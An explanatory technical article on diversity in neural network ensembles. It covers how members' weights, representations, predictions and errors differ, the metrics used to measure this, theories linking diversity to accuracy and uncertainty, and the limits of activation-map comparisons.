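# Feature diversity in neural network ensembles: how it is measured and whether it improves accuracy and uncertainty

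## What is an ensemble, and in what ways can its members differ?

An ensemble is a group of predictors that work on the same task and whose outputs are combined into one prediction, usually by averaging. An ensemble of neural networks tends to be more accurate than a typical member, and the spread among the members' predictions gives some indication of how far to trust the combined one. A common explanation for both benefits is that the members learn different features, meaning that their internal activations encode different properties of the input. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than it sounds, because two networks can differ in several separate ways, and it is easy to cite one kind of difference as evidence for another.

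### From an input to a prediction

A neural network classifier is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input (for an image, its pixel values) and outputs a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activations. Each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a layer's representation as the matrix of its activations on a fixed set of $N$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

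The last layer outputs one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and that probability is the network's confidence.

An ensemble of $k$ members averages these probabilities class by class:

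$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of member $i$. If three members give "cat" 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.6. Three members that each gave 0.6 would produce the same average, so the average alone does not reveal whether the members differed. Anyone who wants that information has to look at the individual predictions.

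### How much the members share

The simplest design is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its members share no weights; each is a complete network with the same architecture but its own random starting weights and training run. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes five members as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that. The main drawback, it notes, is that five members need five times the training, memory and storage of one.

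Most other designs share weights between members to use fewer resources than separate networks. TreeNets, from 2015, share their early layers and then branch at a chosen depth into separate sub-networks. Branching only at the last layer gives a set of output "heads" on one shared body, which needs only slightly more computation and memory than a single network. In BatchEnsemble, from 2020, all members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales the matrix's entries with two short vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 1,008,000. Other methods draw their members from a single training run, for example by saving the network at several points.

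Sharing layers limits how the members can differ. Members that share a body but have separate heads have identical representations up to the last layer, so any disagreement between them must come from the heads.

### Five levels of difference

Two members can differ in:

- their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compare these by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular;
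- their representations, the activations they produce on the same inputs, which scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare;
- the input regions they rely on, such as a dog's ears in one member and the grass behind the dog in another;
- their predictions, either the classes or the full probabilities;
- their errors, the particular inputs that each member gets wrong.

Feature diversity refers to differences in members' representations and in the regions they rely on, while predictive diversity refers to differences in their outputs. Once the correct labels are known, the outputs determine the errors. For nearly every step in the list, small examples show that a difference at one level need not produce a difference at the next.

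Start with the weights. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero (the "ReLU" function):

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

Its weights are 1 and −1 going into the neurons and 2 and 0.5 coming out. Swapping the two neurons turns the list (1, −1, 2, 0.5) into (−1, 1, 0.5, 2), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is exactly 0. Yet $f(3)$ is still 6 and $f(-2)$ is still 1, because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds up its terms. The activations are also the same, except that their columns are swapped. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula for a hidden layer of any width, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many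 other weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. Fort and colleagues found that the weights of networks from different random starts are essentially perpendicular, but this alone does not show that the networks are diverse. They note this problem and also measured predictions.

Representations can also change without affecting the output. In the same small network, doubling the weight going into the first neuron and halving the weight coming out doubles that neuron's activations but leaves the output unchanged.

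Members can also differ in the cues they use. One network may recognise cats mainly by their outline and another mainly by their fur. Ordinary photographs of cats show both cues, so both networks predict "cat" and their outputs don't reveal the difference. Telling them apart requires an unusual image, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used such cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives a similar example from sorting programs, where Quicksort and Mergesort use different steps but always return the same list.

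A member can also encode information that it doesn't rely on for its predictions. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that when texture decides a network's prediction, its intermediate layers may still contain information about shape. Two members could therefore encode both cues equally well and differ only in how much weight their final layers put on each.

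Inferring different representations from different outputs is somewhat safer. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does for heads on a shared body. For the reasons above, different representations don't imply different outputs. Klabunde and colleagues add that agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy.

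Finally, two members can make different predictions but be wrong on the same inputs. For example, one may label a picture of a dog "cat" while the other labels it "fox". This cannot happen with only two classes, because when two members disagree, exactly one is right.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class is correct. A member that classifies 8 of 10 images correctly has an accuracy of 0.8, regardless of its confidence in each prediction.

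Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the probabilities into account by averaging, over all inputs, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the member gave to the correct class. Lower is better. If a member gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct classes of two images, the terms are 0.105 and 0.693, and the NLL is their average, about 0.40. A probability of 0.01 would add a term of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

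Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 70% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7. The standard version, set out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) after earlier work by Naeini and colleagues, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ equally wide bins $B_m$ by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

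$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose five predictions have confidence 0.9 and four of them are right, while five others have confidence 0.6 and three are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.05.

ECE depends partly on the number of bins and the size of the test set. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example of nine predictions that have an ECE of 0.104 with five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE of about 0.18 (counting a confidence of exactly 0.70 in the lower bin). According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), measured ECE also falls as the test set grows, even when calibration stays the same. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little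 unless the bins and the test sets match. A low ECE also need not mean a useful classifier. If 7 of 10 images show cats, a model that always outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0.

The last measure of quality concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on a sine curve only between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but its uncertainty rises, which warns the user. For a classifier, the usual test mixes in-distribution and OOD inputs and checks whether an uncertainty score separates them. The simplest score, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), treats low confidence as high uncertainty. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic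 curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. If two in-distribution images score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.8, the OOD image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for a mid-sized image network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The foreign inputs were photographs of house numbers.

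| Measure | Single network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| NLL (lower is better) | 0.237 | 0.152 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.924 |

Accuracy rises by about one percentage point, while calibration error falls by roughly four fifths. None of the four figures measures diversity, so the table doesn't show whether differences in features contributed to the gains.

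### Measuring how much the members differ in their outputs

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. If they differ on 2 of 10 images, the rate is 0.2. Calculating it doesn't require the correct labels, and it doesn't show which member was right.

Error consistency looks only at right and wrong. Two accurate members will be right together on most inputs whatever they compute inside, so Geirhos and colleagues correct for the overlap that chance alone would produce. If the members have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong is

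$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and with $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

If two members are each right on 80 of 100 images, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is 0.68. If both are right on 72 of those images and both are wrong on 12, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. A $\kappa$ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. The disagreement rate in this example could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.28, depending on how often their answers differ on the 12 images that both get wrong.

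*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets $\kappa$ for two equally accurate classifiers as the probability that one copies the other's result on a given input, if it responds independently whenever it doesn't copy. The paper also notes that $\kappa$ is undefined when both classifiers are perfect and exactly 0 when only one is, and that a gap in accuracy limits how high it can go. Estimates of $\kappa$ are also noisy, and the paper's confidence intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test items.

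Accuracy also distorts the disagreement rate, and more seriously, because the rate has no built-in correction. Two members that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, since they must agree wherever both are right, while two members with 40% error rates can disagree on up to 80%. An inaccurate ensemble therefore tends to look diverse just because its members make more errors. Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the two networks. If the accurate pair disagrees on 6% of inputs and the inaccurate pair on 30%, the raw rates make the inaccurate pair look five times as diverse, but after the division the accurate pair scores 1.2 and the inaccurate pair 0.75.

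Dividing by the error rate is a rough correction. The result depends on which model's error rate is the denominator, as Klabunde and colleagues note. The division also does not put strong and weak models on quite the same scale. Members with fully independent errors would score at least 1.9 at a 5% error rate but no more than 1.6 at 40%. With either measure, comparisons are safer between ensembles of similar accuracy.

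## Why should differences between members improve accuracy and uncertainty?

Averaging several predictions helps when the members' errors partly cancel. For squared error, the usual loss for a network that predicts a number, simple algebra shows exactly how much. Classifiers need a different calculation, which gives a similar result. We need separate arguments, with stronger assumptions, to explain why members trained on the same data should differ at all and why their differences should show what the ensemble has not learned.

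### Squared error and the ambiguity decomposition

Suppose $k$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for an input whose true value is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's squared error splits into three terms:

$$(f_i - y)^2 = (f_i - \bar f)^2 + 2(f_i - \bar f)(\bar f - y) + (\bar f - y)^2$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

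$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) called this spread the ambiguity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. For example, if the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Both predictions are 3 away from their mean of 11, so the ambiguity is 9 and the ensemble's squared error is 1.

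Since the ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble does at least as well as its average member, though not necessarily as well as its best one. But more spread doesn't guarantee a better ensemble. Members that predict 7 and 15 have an ambiguity of 16, but their average error is 17, so the ensemble's error is still 1.

Calculating the ambiguity doesn't require the true value. Because the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the average member's error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. A large ambiguity therefore guarantees a large average error, but the error can also be large when the ambiguity is small. For example, if both members predict 20, the ambiguity is 0 and the error is 100. Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity to choose training examples. While five small networks learned a square wave, their method compared 800 random inputs at a time and added the one with the largest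 ambiguity to the training set. The ensemble reached a lower error than it did with randomly chosen examples.

The identity describes one particular set of trained networks. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to averages over many possible training runs, and to other losses:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

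Bias is the error of a member's typical prediction, variance measures how much its predictions change from one training run to the next, and diversity is the expected ambiguity. More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and often they don't. In one experiment on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden neurons formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members had much less bias and variance. If all members share one architecture and training procedure, diversity cannot exceed their average variance.

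### Classifiers and the Jensen gap

For a classifier with NLL as its loss, only the probability of the correct class matters. Let member $i$ give it probability $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the members' losses is then at least as large as the loss of their average. The difference is the Jensen gap:

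$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(-\ln p_i) - (-\ln \bar p) = \ln\frac{\bar p}{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}}$$

The fraction is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities divided by their geometric mean. It equals 1, and the gap equals 0, only when every member gives the correct class the same probability. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) use the gap to measure predictive diversity in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*.

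If three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, with an average of 0.607. The ensemble gives the class a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.511, so the gap between the two losses is 0.096. Three members that all give 0.6 produce an ensemble with the same loss of 0.511 and no gap. The varied ensemble has a larger gap only because its average member is worse. A larger gap is evidence of a better ensemble only when the average member is equally good.

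Unlike the ambiguity, this gap depends on the label. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the three members above gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to "cat". If the picture shows a dog, the members gave the correct class 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the gap is 0.276 instead of 0.096. Wood and colleagues show that the dependence on the label comes from averaging probabilities. This dependence disappears if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is equivalent to averaging the scores before the softmax. In this example, the gap is then 0.164 for either label.

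Disagreement between members can make an ensemble more or less accurate than its average member. Suppose that three members vote "cat", "cat" and "dog", and the ensemble follows the majority. If the picture shows a cat, the ensemble is right, while the members' average error rate is one third. If it shows a dog, the ensemble is wrong, while their average error rate is two thirds. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever rule combines the votes, the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's depends on the correct label.

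A lower NLL also does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give the example of networks that guess at random. Averaging their predictions lowers the NLL because the loss is convex, but the ensemble's predictions are still guesses. Explaining why ensembles classify more accurately therefore has to involve what the members have learned.

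### Splitting predictive entropy

An ensemble can be unsure of its answer either because every member is unsure or because confident members contradict each other. Entropy separates the two cases. The entropy of a set of class probabilities $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

It is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for two equally likely classes.

Now imagine choosing a member at random and then drawing a class from that member's probabilities. Someone who doesn't know which member was chosen faces the averaged probabilities $\bar p$, with entropy $H(\bar p)$. Someone who does know faces the members' own entropies, which average $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)$. The difference is the information that the choice of member carries about the class, called the mutual information:

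$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2\frac{p_{i,c}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The last term comes from writing each $\bar p_c$ outside the logarithm in $H(\bar p)$ as an average over members and subtracting the members' entropies. It is never negative and is 0 only when all members give the same probabilities.

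Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, with "dog" as the only alternative. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.08 bits, which leaves about 0.92 bits of mutual information. Two members that both give "cat" 0.5 also have a total entropy of 1 bit, but all of it comes from the members' own entropy, so the mutual information is 0.

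Researchers usually use the members' average entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data that more examples would not remove, and mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Gillis and Trappenberg call this interpretation a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the models and their inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) gives an example where it fails. If every member is a linear model and the true relationship is strongly non-linear, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty includes error from the poor fit, which better models could remove.

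Mutual information also differs from the disagreement rate. Two members that give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 predict different classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Two members that give it 0.99 and 0.6 both predict "cat", but their mutual information is about 0.21 bits. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wimmer and colleagues criticised mutual information in 2023 partly because it can stay low when members spread their probabilities widely but differently.

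### Members should diverge away from the training data

Treating mutual information as epistemic uncertainty assumes that members disagree where data is missing. The usual justification is that training forces all members to fit the same examples, so they must nearly agree close to those examples. Further away, the training loss does not determine their outputs, and members with different random starts may extrapolate differently. Krogh and Vedelsby reasoned similarly for squared error that if every member has a low error on the training examples, an input with high ambiguity cannot be very close to any of those examples.

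When two cues, such as a cat's outline and its fur, always occur together in the training set, a member can learn to rely on either one. Members that rely on different cues should disagree about cue-conflict images, in which the cues indicate different classes. If all members rely on the same cue, they may all give the same wrong answer, with no disagreement to signal the error.

A model with only two weights illustrates both the argument and a weakness in it. The model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example has inputs $(1, 0)$ and a true value of 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves $w_1$ to 2 but never changes $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in training. Every member therefore predicts 2 for the training input. For a new input $(1, 3)$, a member predicts $2 + 3w_2$, where $w_2$ still has its random starting value. If the starting values have standard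 deviation $\alpha$, the predictions have standard deviation $3\alpha$.

The members agree on the data and diverge away from it, as the argument predicts. But the size of their disagreement depends on $\alpha$, which the programmer chose. On the same data, the standard deviation is 0.3 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 3 with $\alpha = 1$. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) derives the general formula for linear models with more weights than examples. The ensemble's variance at a new input $x_\star$ is $\alpha^2 \lVert P x_\star \rVert^2$, where $P x_\star$ is the part of the input in directions that the training inputs do not cover. A Bayesian calculation with prior variance $\tau^2$ for each weight gives $\tau^2 \lVert P x_\star \rVert^2$. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty correctly in this case, but its variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ unless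 the two settings are equal.

The argument also assumes that different random starts lead to different solutions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that this largely failed in its ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked points. Despite independent starts, the members made very similar predictions, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. In the classification tasks, the epistemic part of the entropy rarely exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

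Even when members differ, their spread reflects only some sources of uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) isolates the variation from random starts and noise in training, and shows that averaging $m$ runs divides this part by $m$. Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same examples, so their spread does not show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. Rügamer (2026) argues in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that more data may not eliminate epistemic uncertainty, because some can remain when a network has so many weights that the data cannot determine them.

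### Members may learn different sufficient cues

Divergence explains why disagreement might signal missing data, but not why averaging should make a classifier more accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li offer an explanation in their multi-view theory, where each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. A car, for example, has wheels, headlights and windows. Most pictures show several of these, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

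Their simplest case has two classes. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. In 80% of examples, both features of the correct class appear at full strength. In the other 20%, only one of them appears. Every example also contains one feature of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye.

A network trained on this data first learns one feature per class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$, depending on its random starting weights. With these it can correctly classify all the training examples that have both features and half of those that have only one, which together make up 90% of the training set. Once the network classifies these examples with a comfortable margin, they have little further effect on its weights. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorises those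 examples by their noise instead. It ends with perfect training accuracy but only 90% accuracy on new examples.

A second network may learn $v_2$ instead of $v_1$. Consider a new example of class 1 that contains $v_1$ at full strength and $v_3$ at one tenth. A network that has learned $v_2$ and $v_3$ gives class 1 a score of about 0 and the wrong class 0.1, so it narrowly picks the wrong class. A network that has learned $v_1$ and $v_3$ gives them 1 and 0.1. Averaging the two networks gives 0.5 and 0.1, so the ensemble correctly picks class 1. Each network has an equal chance of learning either feature, so the chance that five networks all learn the same one for a given class is 1 in 16.

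The full theorem covers many classes with two features each. If a share $\mu$ of examples show only one feature clearly, a single network misclassifies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ of new examples. A large enough ensemble misclassifies at most $0.001\mu$, and the number of members it needs grows slowly with the number of classes. The proof assumes a two-layer convolutional network, orthogonal features, and correct labels.

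Whether real images have this structure is an empirical question, and *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) accordingly calls the theory a hypothesis. Allen-Zhu and Li report several experiments in its favour:

- On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, averaging ten ResNet-34 networks raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%. On artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which has no such structure, ensembles did no better than single networks.
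- They trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer, and then repeated this with only an eighth of that layer's channels. For one small network, single-model accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.
- They trained single ResNet-34 networks to match an ensemble's probabilities instead of the labels, a method called knowledge distillation. These networks averaged 73.6%, and an ensemble of them reached 75.6%. The smaller gain from averaging fits the idea that each had already learned more of the features.

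The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The channel experiment shows that an intermediate layer carries redundant information, but because the experimenters removed the channels, it doesn't show that random starts alone lead networks to use different cues. Networks that imitate the same ensemble would probably become more alike under almost any theory, which would also reduce the gain from averaging them.

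The theorem is about accuracy, but it suggests a link to uncertainty. When a car faces the camera, members that rely on headlights should be confident and members that rely on wheels should not. Mutual information would then rise on inputs that many single members get wrong. This works only if at least one member has learned the visible cue, because otherwise all members may give similar answers.

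### Does ensemble variance measure ignorance?

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) raise a more basic objection to reading variance as uncertainty. They study random-feature regressors, which are networks that keep their random starting weights in the hidden neurons and train only the output weights. Each member has $D$ hidden neurons and fits $N$ training examples exactly, where $D$ is larger than $N$. They prove that the average prediction of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of one infinitely wide member at every input.

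The members' variance around their average is therefore the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model. It measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member had many more neurons, which may have little to do with how much data there is near the input.

There is a special case in which the Bayesian reading survives. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input $x$ is

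$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}$$

Here $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, and $\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2$ is a constant that depends on the infinitely wide model. Ranking inputs by variance then gives the same order as ranking them by Bayesian uncertainty, but the size of the variance still depends on the width. With six training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 hidden neurons cuts the variance about tenfold, although the ensemble has no more data. With ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, the two rankings no longer match either. In a test with six examples and 200 neurons, Dern and colleagues found that the variance and the Bayesian uncertainty differed substantially across the input range.

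The theorem covers regression with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Dern and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on a housing dataset, where ensembles and single larger networks with the same total number of weights had similar errors. An earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), found that an ensemble's diversity on OOD inputs correlates strongly with the improvement from using one larger network.

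The theorem applies to deep ensembles only to the extent that fixed random features are a fair model of networks that learn their features. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that they are not. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with one type of fixed-feature model, averaging ten separately trained models gave 73.3% accuracy, while training all ten jointly as one large model gave 74.7%. With ResNet-34 networks, which learn their features, the separately trained ensemble did better, reaching 95.0% compared with 93.1% for joint training. However, a single ResNet-34 of twice the width reached 95.5%, so a larger network could still match the ensemble's accuracy. The multi-view theory also does not answer the objection about uncertainty, because it does not predict how large the members' variance should be.

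## What can activation maps show about the members?

The multi-view theory predicts that separately trained networks will rely on different cues, for example one on a car's wheels and another on its headlights. An activation map shows where in an image a network responds, so it seems to offer a direct way to check this. If one member's map is bright on the wheels and another's on the headlights, the members appear to use different features. Several papers on ensembles present such maps as evidence of feature diversity, but the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers compute and compare the maps.

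### From a class score to a map

The simplest kind of map, gradient saliency, goes back at least to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). To make one, a researcher feeds an image $x$ to the network, picks a class $y$, and calculates how much the class score $f_y$ would change if each pixel changed slightly:

$$S(x) = \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The map is bright where this derivative is large. If the score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the map is (3, 0.5) for every input. The first pixel is brighter even when $x_1$ is 0 and adds nothing to the score, because the map shows sensitivity rather than contribution. Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, and a variant called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of several copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

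Grad-CAM, named in the title of *Grad-CAM* (2016), starts from a later layer. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the image. Grad-CAM takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the channels $A^k$ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Choose a score, usually a class score $f_y$, and calculate its derivative with respect to every cell of every channel.
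3. Average the derivatives over the $Z$ cells $u$ of each channel, which gives the channel a single weight $\alpha_k$.
4. Add up the weighted channels and replace negative values with zero.

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u} \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A^k_u}, \qquad S = \mathrm{relu}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose the layer has two channels of 2 × 2 cells. The first responds to ears and has the value 4 in its top left cell. The second responds to grass and has the value 4 in its bottom right cell. All other cells are 0. The class score is $w_1$ times the average of the first channel plus $w_2$ times the average of the second. Raising any cell of the first channel raises the score by $w_1/4$ per unit, so $\alpha_1 = w_1/4$, and likewise $\alpha_2 = w_2/4$. The map has the value $w_1$ in the top left and $w_2$ in the bottom right, with negative values set to 0. With weights of 2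 and 1, the ears are twice as bright as the grass. With weights of 2 and −1, the grass disappears from the map, although the network uses it as evidence against the class.

The comparison also depends on which class score each map is computed for. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) compares networks trained with different image alterations, using the class that each network predicts, even where the predictions differ. Two maps can then differ only because one was computed for "cat" and the other for "dog".

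### Comparing two maps

The cosine similarity that Fort and colleagues used for weights also works for maps, with each map written out as a list of numbers:

$$\cos(S_1, S_2) = \frac{S_1 \cdot S_2}{\lVert S_1\rVert\,\lVert S_2\rVert}$$

Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, so the cosine similarity between two maps lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, weights of 2 and 1 give the map (2, 0, 0, 1), and weights of 1 and 2 give (1, 0, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8.

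Another approach keeps only the brightest cells of each map and computes their intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells selected in both maps divided by the number selected in at least one. If we keep only the single brightest cell, the same two maps have an IoU of 0 because they cover the same two places but rank them differently. IoU therefore makes them look completely different, although they look similar under the previous measure.

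Cosine similarity and IoU are hard to interpret without a baseline. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computed masks of the pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output for 100 photographs, then repeated this after replacing all the network's weights with random ones. The masks of the trained and random networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 and an IoU of 0.04. Two members' masks with a cosine similarity of 0.36 would therefore be no more alike than those of a trained and an untrained network.

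A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a short string of bits, so that similar pictures get similar strings. The "average hash" shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey pixels and writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the mean and 0 for the others. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits, out of 64, in which their hashes differ. With only four pixels, the brightness values 9, 1, 2, 8 become 1001 and 8, 2, 7, 3 become 1010, so their distance is 2. Hashes of unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, or 32.

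### Hashing features in pruned and snapshot ensembles

Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Interpretable Diversity Analysis*, used hashes to compare two low-compute ways of building an ensemble from one trained network. A snapshot ensemble consists of copies saved as the network continues training. The other method, which they call Prune and Tune, creates members in pairs from the trained network. One member of each pair keeps a random half of the weights, and the other keeps the remaining half. Both then train briefly to recover their accuracy.

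Whitaker and Whitley hashed feature visualisations, which show what a single channel responds to rather than where a network responds in a photograph. The procedure for making one starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase that channel's activation. Because all members came from the same parent network, Whitaker and Whitley could compare each channel with the same-numbered channel in another member. This doesn't work for separately trained networks, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary.

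They took one pair of members from each ensemble and visualised all 1,024 channels of the last convolutional layer. These are the mean distances in bits, each with a reported margin of 0.25 to 0.28:

| Type of hash | Snapshot pair | Pruned pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.85 | 31.16 |
| Perceptual | 30.77 | 31.19 |
| Difference | 31.55 | 31.60 |
| Wavelet | 30.94 | 31.17 |

The pruned pair has the larger distance in every row, and Whitaker and Whitley conclude that pruning produces significantly more diverse representations. But the gaps range only from 0.05 to 0.42 bits out of 64. All the distances are also close to the 32 bits expected for unrelated images, even for the snapshots, which the paper describes as highly correlated. Either nearly every channel came to respond to a different feature during the extra training, or the hashes mostly reflect random detail in the images. The second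 explanation is plausible because each visualisation starts from different noise and the procedure randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image at every step. One could test it by visualising the same channel of the same network twice and measuring the distance, but the paper does not report this control.

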